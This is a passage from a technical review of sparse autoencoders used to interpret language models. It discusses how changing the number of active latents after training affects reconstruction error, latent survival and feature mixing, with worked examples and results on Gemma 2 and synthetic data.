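All the similarities in the plot are below about 0.2, but even 0.1 is well above chance, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, positive or negative. The result supports the partial-sum explanation, because the latents that a lower $k$ removes first are the ones that overlap most with their neighbours. It doesn't show how much of the error the overlap causes, which would require the similarities between all pairs of dropped latents and the latents' values.

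*From Flat to Hierarchical* examines overlap across larger groups of latents, using a measure called the Babel function. For a group size $r$, it takes the dictionary direction and the group of $r$ other directions with the largest total overlap:

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\; \max_{j \notin S}\; \sum_{i \in S} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

With $r = 1$, this is the largest similarity between any two directions. TopK dictionaries had low values as a whole, so most of their directions were close to orthogonal. But the latents that fired together on an input often had correlated directions. A TopK encoder scores every latent against the same input, so two latents with similar directions tend to get high scores together, even if one would have been enough.

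### Above the training k

The same scoring explains why adding latents eventually makes reconstruction worse. Suppose the dictionary in the example has a third direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is useful on other inputs, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the input, divided by 1.28. On the input $(1.6, 0)$, the first two latents score 1, as before, and the third scores $0.96 / 1.28 = 0.75$. At $k = 2$, TopK sets the third score to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. At $k = 3$, the third latent adds $0.75 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ to the already correct sum, which raises the squared error from 0 to 0.56.

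The third latent's score comes entirely from its overlap with the latents already in use. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* derives the general form. If the encoder and decoder share weights, there are no biases, and $k$ latents reconstruct the input exactly, then the score of an unused latent $j$ is $\sum_i z_i\, d_i \cdot d_j$, summed over the latents in use. In TopK training, this score only has to rank below the top $k$, not reach zero. On tokens where it ranks below the top $k$, the latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss.

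In general, adding a latent with value $a$ and a direction $d$ of length 1 to a sum that leaves the error vector $r$ changes the squared error by

$$a^2 - 2a\,(r \cdot d).$$

This is an improvement only if $r \cdot d$ exceeds $a/2$, so the latent must point towards something still missing, and its value must be less than twice the missing amount. The latents just below the cut-off probably often meet this condition. A latent ranked 65th on one token may be among the top 64 on many similar tokens, where training has adjusted its value, and some tokens contain more than 64 latents can capture. Further down the ranking, more of the scores come from overlap alone. The error would therefore fall slightly just above the training $k$ and then rise, as Gao and colleagues observed.

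The effective rank of an autoencoder's co-activations, also measured on the TinyStories model, supports the same conclusion. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in which the latents fire together. For the TopK autoencoder, it declined slowly as the inference $k$ grew, then dropped sharply once $k$ passed its training value. The additional latents were therefore largely the same ones across many inputs. They would have varied more if they had captured what was missing from each input's reconstruction.

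An encoder that chooses latents one at a time can prevent this rise in error. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, build one on matching pursuit, a signal-processing method. It picks the dictionary direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. A latent whose content is already in the reconstruction therefore gets a low score. They prove that step $t$ lowers the squared error by exactly $z_t^2$, where $z_t$ is the value of the latent chosen at that step, so the error can never increase.

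On the input $(1.6, 0)$, with only the original pair of directions, matching pursuit first picks one of them with a value of 1.28, which lowers the squared error from 2.56 to 0.92. It then picks the other with a value of 0.92, which leaves an error of 0.07. TopK reached zero error with two latents because its encoder was trained to give both values at once. The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons with other autoencoders. One trained at $k = 1$ could still do better than the first step of matching pursuit, which is limited by the directions in its dictionary. On DINOv2, matching pursuit was the only tested design whose error kept falling at every inference $k$, but its encoder has to run once for every latent it selects.

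### Why BatchTopK keeps improving

BatchTopK autoencoders don't show the same rise. Balagansky and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 128 active latents, and its reconstruction kept improving as they raised the average to 512. They note that such high values are rare in practice.

They explain this by saying that BatchTopK training already mixes different values of $k$. Bussmann and colleagues did observe that the number of active features varies widely between tokens. During training, a TopK autoencoder with $k = 128$ never reconstructs a token from more than 128 features, whereas a BatchTopK autoencoder with the same average does so for many tokens, and its loss includes the error of those reconstructions.

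This probably explains the improvement just above 128, but it is less convincing near 512. At 512, the average token has four times as many latents as it did in training, and few training tokens probably had that many. Balagansky and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

The shared cut-off may also help. If overlap gives a latent a high score on a simple token, the score can exceed the batch's cut-off. The latent then enters the reconstruction and adds to the error, and the resulting gradient lowers its score. Scores below the cut-off never get this correction, but each can add only a small value if someone raises $k$ later. Under TopK, uncorrected scores just below the cut-off can be large on a token with large pre-activations, so they add more error when a higher $k$ includes them.

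BatchTopK reconstructs clearly better than TopK when $k$ is raised above its training value. When $k$ is lowered, both do worse than an autoencoder trained at the lower value. BatchTopK's loss includes sums of many different lengths across tokens, but each token contributes only the sum of all its active latents, so the partial sums for that token are not trained.

### Cutting a ReLU autoencoder after training

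With an L1 penalty, removing weak latents after training sometimes works better than retraining. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of getting a ReLU autoencoder to a given L0: training it with a high penalty, or training it with a low penalty, which leaves more latents active, and then removing the weakest with a TopK or a threshold. The second way sometimes gave lower error, and they credit another group with finding this independently. The choice between a TopK and a threshold made almost no difference.

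Shrinkage is a likely reason. In the earlier example with a single feature of strength 1, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ halved the latent value, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the error is only 0.01. A high penalty removes weak latents but also shrinks the strong ones. Removing the weak latents after training avoids this extra shrinkage. The cut autoencoder still uses the directions it learned for a higher L0, which would explain why it reconstructs better only some of the time.

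This advantage shouldn't carry over to TopK autoencoders. Retraining them at a lower $k$ doesn't penalize the latent values, so it improves the directions without shrinking the activations.

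## Which latents stay in use when k is lowered

Lowering $k$ on a trained autoencoder removes the weakest active latents from every token. A latent that is weak on one token may be strong on another, so most latents fire less often. Some almost stop firing, and how many do depends partly on the training loss.

### Rank and firing frequency

A TopK encoder ranks the latents on a token in the same order at any $k$, so the latents active at $k = 32$ are the first 32 of the 128 that were active at $k = 128$. Let $r_i$ be the rank of latent $i$ on a token, and $f_i(k)$ the fraction of tokens on which it fires at a given $k$. For an autoencoder trained at $K$ and run at a lower $k$,

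$$f_i(k) = f_i(K) \cdot P(r_i \le k \mid r_i \le K).$$

The second factor is the share of the latent's old firings in which it ranked within the lower $k$.

Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 1,000 at $k = 128$ but ranks in the top 32 in only 0.5 percent of those firings. At $k = 32$ it fires on 5 tokens in a million, which is half the cutoff of 1 in 100,000, so it counts as almost dead. A second latent fires one-twentieth as often as the first at $k = 128$, on 1 token in 20,000, but ranks in the top 32 every time. Its frequency is therefore the same at $k = 32$, five times the cutoff.

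The more often a latent fired before, the smaller the share it needs to keep:

| Frequency at $k = 128$ | Share of firings it must keep to stay at the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50% |

Each token keeps 32 of its 128 active latents, so 25 percent of all firings remain. If each latent kept exactly this share, only latents that initially fired on fewer than 4 in 100,000 tokens would become almost dead. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the average latent fires on 1 token in 512 at $k = 128$, so it would become almost dead only if it kept no more than about 0.5 percent of its firings.

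When k is lowered, the latents most likely to stay in use are those that are strong when they fire, even if they fire rarely. A latent for an unusual name could survive if it dominates the few tokens where the name appears. Latents that mostly make small corrections to a sum of stronger ones are most at risk of dropping out. Strength is relative to the other latents on the same token, so a latent that fires mainly on tokens with many strong latents can drop out even if its own values are large.

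### Survival under a common threshold

BatchTopK autoencoders usually run with one threshold $\theta$ for the whole dictionary. To lower the average L0, one raises the threshold from $\theta$ to some higher $\theta'$. If $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, its new frequency is

$$f_i(\theta') = f_i(\theta) \cdot P(z_i > \theta' \mid z_i > \theta).$$

Whether a latent stays in use depends only on its own values. If they never exceed $\theta'$, it stops firing, even if it was the strongest latent on every token where it used to fire.

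In the earlier example of two tokens, the pre-activations were 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on token A, and 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2 on token B. A threshold of 2.5 keeps three latents on A and none on B, while TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the strongest latent on each token. A latent that fires only on tokens like B, and is the strongest there, would therefore survive under TopK but disappear under the threshold. The reverse would happen to a latent that is always third on tokens like A. Raising a common threshold favours latents that fire on tokens with long activation vectors, because pre-activations on those tokens tend to be larger.

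### Whether rare latents tend to be weak

The survival rule treats a latent's frequency and its strength as separate quantities, but they may be related. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, although they reworded the text instead of lowering $k$. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and checked whether the latents active on each original were still active on its paraphrase.

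For an autoencoder with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, Huang and colleagues sorted the firings into eight equal groups by how far the latent's score was above the cut-off. Paraphrasing the text removed 94.1 percent of the firings in the group nearest the cut-off (average rank 120), 44.7 percent in a middle group (average rank 56), and 0.6 percent in the strongest group (average rank 10). Lowering $k$ to 32 would leave roughly the two strongest groups, in which paraphrasing removed 0.6 and 8 percent. A lower $k$ therefore mostly removes firings that a change of wording could also have removed. These ranks describe whole passages, because the activation vectors were averaged over all the tokens of each text before encoding.

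They also found that rarer latents were less stable. Latents active on between 0.5 and 5 percent of inputs remained active on 58.5 percent of paraphrases, compared with 95.6 percent for latents active on at least half of all inputs. They attribute this to rarer latents often being close to the cut-off. If so, rare latents, which already fire less often, would also lose a larger share of their firings when $k$ is lowered.

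But more frequent latents were not consistently more stable. Latents active on 5 to 50 percent of inputs did only slightly better than the rarer group, at 61.7 percent. In a much smaller autoencoder, with 768 latents and $k = 16$, they did worse, at 51.9 percent compared with 79.5, though this was a single training run. Huang and colleagues also excluded latents active on less than 0.5 percent of inputs from these averages, which removed about three quarters of the latents that fired at all. The average latent in a dictionary of 65,536 at $k = 128$ would fall in the excluded range, so the result doesn't rule out a large number of very rare latents that are strong when they fire.

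### Counting almost-dead latents on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues counted how many latents almost stop firing when $k$ is lowered. They compared TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at $k = 128$ with one trained on a multi-level loss, running each at 128, 64 and 32 active latents. The multi-level loss averages the errors of reconstructions that use only the strongest 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 128 latents.

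At $k = 128$, the three autoencoders had similar numbers of almost-dead latents. As $k$ fell, many more latents became almost dead in the TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders than in the multi-level one. Balagansky and colleagues give the counts only in a plot. Its vertical axis is labeled up to 500, so even the largest count is less than 1 percent of the dictionary.

They also counted the almost-dead latents in BatchTopK autoencoders trained at each of the lower values of $k$. This control is necessary because a lower $k$ reduces firing frequencies whatever the autoencoder has learned, so some latents will fall below the cutoff of 0.00001 for this reason alone. With 65,536 latents, the mean frequency is $128/65{,}536 \approx 0.00195$ at $k = 128$, which is 195 times the cutoff, and $32/65{,}536 \approx 0.00049$ at $k = 32$, which is 49 times the cutoff.

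Latents in an autoencoder trained at $k = 32$, the control, fire at the same mean frequency as those in one trained at 128 and run at 32. Any difference between the two autoencoders' counts must therefore come from how the firings are spread over the dictionary. The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of lowering $k$, because its count can include latents that died during its own training. In their text, Balagansky and colleagues compare only the three autoencoders trained at 128 and don't discuss the control's counts.

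That comparison doesn't need the control, because all three autoencoders have the same mean frequency at any given $k$. A difference in mean frequency therefore can't explain why the multi-level autoencoder keeps more latents in use.

### Frequency and activation size

Balagansky and colleagues also plotted the distributions of how often each latent fires and of its average squared value when it fires, for all three autoencoders. The multi-level autoencoder had more latents with large values, and its firing frequencies were skewed towards the low end. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that the multi-level loss encourages latents to be the strongest on a token, because the loss includes the error of reconstructing the token from one latent.

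This fits the survival rule. Lower firing frequencies alone would put more latents near the cutoff. If fewer latents nevertheless fall below it when $k$ is lowered, the rarer ones must keep a larger share of their firings, as they would if they ranked high when they fired.

The plots don't fully support this argument because they show frequency and size separately, so the latents with large values may not be the rare ones. Survival also depends on how a latent's value compares with those of the other latents on the same token, which the plots don't show. Plotting each latent's frequency against its typical rank would test the explanation directly.

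### How the cutoff affects the count

Whether a latent counts as in use depends on an arbitrary cutoff for how often it fires, and the choice of cutoff can greatly change the result. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* gives an extreme example from a one-layer language model. Its TopK autoencoder had 2,048 latents and $k = 256$, so each latent fired on 12.5 percent of tokens on average. Over a million tokens, 99.3 percent of the latents fired at least once, but 75.4 percent fired at less than a tenth of the average rate. A cutoff at a tenth of the average rate would therefore count only about a quarter of the latents as in use.

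The second criterion sets the cutoff as a fraction of the average rate $k/h$, where $h$ is the number of latents, instead of fixing it at 1 in 100,000. This cutoff falls in proportion to $k$, which removes the arithmetic effect. On Gemma 2, 1 in 100,000 is 1/195 of the average rate at $k = 128$. The same fraction at $k = 32$ gives a cutoff of 2.5 in a million. The first latent in the example above, which falls from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in a million, would pass this test but fails the absolute one.

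Collecting examples of a latent firing requires an absolute cutoff, because a latent that fires on 5 tokens in a million will yield few examples whatever the average rate is. A relative cutoff is better for testing whether lowering $k$ makes the firings less evenly distributed across latents. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* uses two relative cutoffs, a tenth and a half of the average rate, and accepts a difference between autoencoders only if it has the same direction under both. The almost-dead counts on Gemma 2 use a single cutoff.

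Very low cutoffs also require a lot of text. In a sample of a million tokens, a latent that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens will fire ten times on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Many latents close to the cutoff would therefore be misclassified by chance.

### Lost latents and reconstruction error

Balagansky and colleagues counted almost-dead latents to find out why ordinary autoencoders reconstruct poorly when $k$ is below its training value. In their data, TopK and BatchTopK lose more latents than the multi-level autoencoder and have higher error at low $k$. But this is a correlation across three autoencoders on one layer of one language model. They repeated the reconstruction experiment on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but did not report almost-dead counts for it.

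Lost latents are unlikely to cause most of the error because there are too few of them. If 500 latents become almost dead at $k = 32$, and they fired at the average rate of 1 in 512 tokens at $k = 128$, then together they supplied about one of the 128 active latents on a typical token. Lowering $k$ to 32 removes 96 latents from that token, so about 95 of those still fire often enough elsewhere to count as in use. Even if the lost latents had fired at ten times the average rate, they would account for only about ten of the 96.

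A more likely explanation is that the training loss affects both outcomes. TopK training optimises only the full sum of 128 latents, so it doesn't directly train the shorter sums or push every latent to rank among the first 32 on some tokens. The multi-level loss trains the shorter sums, which could lower the error at $k = 32$ even if no latent in either autoencoder became almost dead. Deleting the lost latents at $k = 128$ and measuring the increase in error would show how much they had contributed, but Balagansky and colleagues don't report such a test.

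*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* instead found that, across nine ways of training an autoencoder at the same $k$, those that reconstructed better had more rarely used latents. The rank correlation was 0.90 with the cutoff for rare use set at a tenth of the average rate, and 0.78 with it set at half. The plain TopK autoencoder had three quarters of its latents below the lower cutoff and explained 90.0 percent of the variance. Adding a penalty on squared activations left almost no latents below that cutoff but reduced the explained variance to 84.6 percent.

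This was an exploratory analysis of one small model, and none of the autoencoders ran at a lower $k$ than in training. Its lower cutoff, 1.25 percent of tokens, is more than a thousand times the cutoff used for Gemma 2. The result therefore doesn't contradict the measurements on Gemma 2, but it shows that an autoencoder can use its latents unevenly and still reconstruct well.

### Latents that die during training

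An autoencoder trained at a low $k$ can also have many unused latents, but these died during training because other latents outranked them on every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar effect in JumpReLU autoencoders, where latents can fall below their learned thresholds, but TopK's hard selection makes the effect stronger. A latent that drops out when someone lowers $k$ after training has already learned its direction, so it fires again when $k$ returns to its old value. If a latent died early in training, raising $k$ may only bring back a direction that never became useful.

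Latents that die during training are harder to revive when $k$ is low. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* reports that, in autoencoders trained on a weather-forecasting network, dead latents took much longer to revive at lower $k$, especially when the dictionary was large. The amount of data needed to get 90 percent of the latents firing followed roughly a power law in $k$, and some runs never reached 90 percent.

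This may be partly because each input trains fewer latents when $k$ is lower. With 65,536 latents, the reconstruction loss updates the average latent on 1 token in 512 at $k = 128$, but on only 1 in 2,048 at $k = 32$. Newly revived latents would then take longer to become competitive.

Longer training may solve the problem of dead latents in some cases. MacMillan and Ouellette used each data point only once in their weather experiments, and they suggest that different settings of the auxiliary loss might also help. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on numerical representations of paper abstracts. Dead latents appeared only at $k = 16$, and all of them were firing again by the end of training.

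Unused latents can also distort comparisons between dictionary sizes. For the sparser autoencoders on the weather network, enlarging the dictionary did not measurably change the reconstruction error. MacMillan and Ouellette note that this could be because these autoencoders never revived their dead latents, in which case the added latents would have gone unused.

### What the surviving latents represent

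Balagansky and colleagues did not examine which latents survive when k is lowered or what those latents represent. They scored how well automatically written descriptions predict when a latent fires, but their TopK and BatchTopK scores come from separate autoencoders trained at k = 32 and k = 128. The scores therefore don't show whether the latents that survive a lower k in an autoencoder trained at 128 are easier or harder to interpret than those that drop out.

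A latent that stays in use when $k$ is lowered keeps its direction but fires on fewer tokens. For example, a latent that fires strongly on names of Canadian cities and weakly on words about snow may fire only on the city names at a lower $k$. A description based on its firings at $k = 128$ would then be too broad at $k = 32$.

Removing weak firings could make latents easier to describe. Gao and colleagues used an automatic method that describes each latent by the token patterns on which it fires. At a similar L0, the share of firings that the patterns covered was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK produces fewer spurious activations because it sets small values to zero. Lowering $k$ after training also removes small values, so it might have a similar effect, but Gao and colleagues compared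 separately trained autoencoders.

However, the removed firings are not necessarily noise. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that drop out after paraphrasing represent concepts a person would recognise. They add that some rare latents may encode wording or syntax, which a paraphrase is supposed to change. Such a latent could be weak and unstable and still represent a real property of the text.

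A high number of active latents does not guarantee that they match the features in the data. In tests with known features, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that a matching-pursuit autoencoder had only two dead latents but recovered the features less accurately than the paper's own method.

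## What a wrong sparsity target does to the features learned

An autoencoder trained at a low $k$ usually reconstructs the data better than one whose $k$ was lowered after training, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that it can learn the wrong directions. An autoencoder allowed to use fewer latents than there are features present can lower its error by learning latents that each mix parts of several features.

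### True L0

The argument starts from the *true L0*, the average number of features active on an input. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, the true L0 is $\sum_i p_i$, even if the features are correlated. For example, five features that are each active on 40 percent of inputs have a true L0 of 2.

In most of the experiments on synthetic data, the features are orthogonal, and each active feature has a random positive strength. The ground-truth autoencoder, which has the correct dictionary, uses the features themselves as its encoder and decoder weights and has zero biases. It reconstructs every input exactly if it can use one latent for each active feature.

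### Two features and one latent

The smallest case has two orthogonal features of length 1, each with strength 1 when active. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both features occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the remaining 20 percent. The true L0 is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.2$, but the autoencoder, which has two latents, may use only one per input. Its encoder and decoder share weights and it has no biases, so an active latent with direction $l$ reconstructs an input $x$ as $(l \cdot x)\,l$, the projection of $x$ onto $l$.

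Suppose each latent matches one feature. The autoencoder reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features occur, it reconstructs only one, which leaves a squared error of 1. The expected error is 0.4.

Now keep the second latent at $f_2$ and mix some of feature 2 into the first:

$$l_1 = \frac{0.6\,f_1 + 0.4\,f_2}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}}.$$

| Input | Probability | Error with separate latents | Error with the mixed latent |
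|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on both kinds of input, but the separate latents are badly wrong on one of them, and squaring penalises one large error more than two small ones. The mixed latent's weight of 0.6 is close to the best value of about 0.618, which gives the lowest error, 0.153.

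The proof excludes an even better dictionary for this example by fixing the second latent at $f_2$. If one latent points along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1 + f_2$, each kind of input has a latent that fits it perfectly and the error is zero. This dictionary is still wrong, because feature 2 has no latent of its own. Mixing can therefore also produce a latent for a whole combination of features. With dozens of features active in changing combinations, a dictionary can't hold a latent for every combination.

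### The general result

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of features. They assume that the features are orthogonal, that there is one latent per feature, that the encoder and decoder share weights, that there are no biases, and that TopK selects the latents. Starting from the correct dictionary, they tilt latent $i$ slightly towards another feature $j$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

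Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features on an input. The important inputs are those on which both features are active but only latent $i$ ranks in the top $k$. Call this event $A$. The correct dictionary loses feature $j$ completely there, at a cost of $m_j^2$. After the tilt, latent $i$ supplies a little of the missing feature, and the error from the two features becomes

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j.$$

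The tilt does harm on other inputs. If feature $j$ is absent, latent $i$ now adds some of it anyway, and if latent $j$ is also active, the reconstruction contains too much of it. But this harm grows with $\varepsilon^2$. For two features of strength 1 and a tilt of 0.01, the saving on an input in $A$ is about 0.02, while the harm on any other input is at most about 0.0002. The slope of the expected error at the correct dictionary is therefore

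$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

which is negative whenever $A$ has a positive probability. So the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there.

Event $A$ occurs for some pair of features if any input has more than $k$ active features. This always happens when $k$ is below the true L0, but it can also happen when $k$ equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average. If five features were independent and each active on 40 percent of inputs, the true L0 would be 2, but about 32 percent of inputs would contain three or more of them. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ would have to drop at least one active feature on each of those inputs, so under the theorem's assumptions it would mix features too. Plain TopK may have no single $k$ that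 suits every input in such data.

The experiments largely avoid this problem by using BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. They expect the same results because the two designs are so similar, but matching $k$ to the true L0 means something different in TopK, where every input gets the same number of latents.

### The sign of the mixing

The theorem doesn't fully explain the experimental results. Both strengths are positive in event $A$, so the slope is negative for every pair of features that occur together, and each latent should gain a positive part of the other feature. But in the experiments, latents gained a positive part only of features positively correlated with their own. They gained a negative part of negatively correlated features and no part of uncorrelated ones.

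According to a remark after the theorem, this happens because correlation determines the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$. That can't be right, because $m_i m_j$ is positive and so is its average. If two features never occur together, event $A$ never happens for them, so the formula gives no reason for them to mix in either direction.

The likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the trained autoencoders have but the theorem leaves out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't calculate its effect, though the calculation is short.

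Consider the inputs on which latent $j$ is silent, and let $b_j$ be the amount of feature $j$ in the bias. Latent $i$ has the value $z_i$, which is zero when it is silent. If it tilts towards feature $j$ by a small $\varepsilon$, the reconstruction contains approximately $b_j + \varepsilon z_i$ of feature $j$. The input contains $m_j$, so the average squared error along this direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m_j - b_j - \varepsilon z_i)^2\big].$$

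Before the tilt, the best value of $b_j$ is the average strength $\mathbb{E}[m_j]$ over these inputs. The inputs on which latent $j$ fires don't affect this choice, because there the latent makes up the difference between the bias and the true amount. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at zero gives

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(m_j - \mathbb{E}[m_j])\big] = -2\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, m_j).$$

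The tilt's other effects are again proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The bias turns the product into a covariance, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose two features are each active with strength 1 on 40 percent of inputs, but only the first has a latent.

| Share of inputs with both features | Average product | Covariance | Mixing with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.06 | negative |
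| 16% (independent) | 0.16 | 0 | none |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.09 | positive |

In the first row, the bias adds 0.4 of feature 2 to every reconstruction. But when feature 1 is active, feature 2 is present only a quarter of the time, so the bias adds 0.15 too much on average. A small negative amount of feature 2 in the first latent corrects for this. Without a bias, the average product would determine the sign, and it is positive in all three rows.

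In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with one latent for two features, which is almost exactly this situation. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first feature, and the bias contained the second at a strength of 0.2, its probability of being active. When the second feature was half as likely to be active with the first as without it, the latent also gained a negative component of the second feature. The cause was too few latents rather than too low an L0, but the calculation applies in both cases because no active latent represents the second feature.

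The covariance also suggests that the two selection rules differ. With BatchTopK and a large batch, whether latent $j$ is silent depends almost entirely on its own score, so the covariance is close to zero for independent features. With TopK, latent $j$ is silent when enough other latents outrank it. Among the inputs where latent $j$ is silent, feature $j$ is then present mainly when many other features are active, so the covariance is positive even for independent features. If this is right, TopK autoencoders should mix unrelated features.

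The calculation gives only the direction in which training moves away from the correct dictionary, not how much mixing occurs or what the final dictionary looks like.

### Experiments on five features

The smallest experiment has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40 percent of inputs. The first feature correlates at 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five features exactly at an L0 of 2, the true value.

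Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary so that an unlucky starting point could not explain any mixing. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature and no component of each other. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of the first feature was negative.

With L0 held at 1.8, the amount of mixing rose and fell with the correlation as it varied from −0.5 to 0.5. At zero correlation there was no mixing, even though L0 was still too low. This is the strongest evidence that the covariance predicts mixing better than the product does, because independent features sometimes occur together, so the product would predict positive mixing.

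Mixing also grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features too little to measure mixing systematically. The pattern of signs remained, with more noise, when the features overlapped slightly instead of being orthogonal. This test used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 damaged these autoencoders too much.

Negative mixing could be common in a language model, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such a latent would respond slightly less to a French poem that mentioned Harry Potter, even though the mention is irrelevant to whether the text is French poetry.

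### Experiments on 50 features

A larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features. The paper states that their firing probabilities fall steadily from 0.345 for the first feature to 0.05 for the last. These add up to only about 9.9, but the paper gives a true L0 of 11, so the probabilities used in the experiment were probably about a tenth higher.

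Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The autoencoder trained at 11 learned the features exactly. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

The online post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports a similar pattern on 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. At $k = 4$, the autoencoder mixed the first feature, which was correlated with all the others, into the other features' latents. At $k = 3$, the latents for roughly the more frequent half of the features no longer matched them at all. Raising $k$ to 6 was mildly harmful and raising it to 8 broke most latents, but neither systematically mixed correlated features.

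Setting $k$ too high harms the learned features for a different reason. When an autoencoder may use more latents than there are features present, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, so minimising the error does not favour the correct one. Suppose that only one of two features is active at a time and $k$ is 2. A dictionary with the directions $f_1$ and $f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_1$ can reconstruct feature 2 as the second direction plus half of the first, so it has zero error, as the correct dictionary does. At $k = 1$ it could not reconstruct feature 2 exactly, so minimising the error would favour the correct dictionary.

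JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn their own thresholds, were less sensitive to the experimenter's choice of sparsity setting. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the sparsity penalty on the 50-feature data, L0 settled close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalties. Training with a penalty can therefore reach the true L0 even if the experimenter doesn't know it in advance, at least on data this simple. TopK and BatchTopK can't do this because the experimenter fixes the number of active latents.

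### The correct L0 for a smaller dictionary

All of these autoencoders had one latent for every feature. Autoencoders trained on real language models probably have far fewer latents than the model has features, which makes a correct L0 harder to define.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, using values of $k$ from 1 to 20. They expected the autoencoders to learn the first 25 features because those are the most frequent. These features have a true L0 of 7.6, compared with 11 for all 50. The autoencoders with $k$ near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, but even those latents mixed in parts of the other 25 features, because those features had no latents of their own.

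The correct L0 therefore depends on both the data and the size of the dictionary, and a smaller dictionary should have a lower L0. It also depends on which features the dictionary learns. Those were easy to guess here because the features had a known order of frequency.

*SynthSAEBench* has a more realistic mismatch between features and latents, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and autoencoders with 4,096 latents. The features overlap, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a general one is. The true L0 is 34, but an L0 of 25 worked well for most designs, perhaps because a smaller dictionary needs fewer active latents.

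No L0 gave correct latents on this data. The benchmark scores each latent by how well it detects the feature closest to its direction. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires). The best design peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, so the best L0 on data like this may depend on whether a user cares more about missed occurrences or false alarms.

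### Plots of error against L0

Researchers usually compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. The synthetic experiments give a reason to distrust such plots.

On the 50-feature data, the ground-truth autoencoder has a higher error than the trained ones whenever L0 is below 11. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error over 100,000 samples is 4.88, while the autoencoder trained at that L0 has an error of 2.73 despite its incorrect latents. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports an error of 0.53 for the correct autoencoder when $k$ is reduced from 5 to 4, and 0.42 for the one trained at $k = 4$. A training method that always found the correct features would therefore look worse than existing methods on a plot of error against L0.

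On Gemma 2, an autoencoder trained at $k = 32$ reconstructed better with 32 latents than one trained at $k = 128$. Part of this advantage could come from mixing, so we can't tell from the lower error alone whether the autoencoder trained at 32 represents the model's features better or worse.

The experiments undermine the inference from lower error to better features, but this objection applies only below the true L0, because at or above it the correct dictionary reconstructs the synthetic data as well as any other. Lower error also doesn't always come from mixing. In the earlier two-token example, BatchTopK reduced the total error with the same directions as TopK by distributing the active latents differently.

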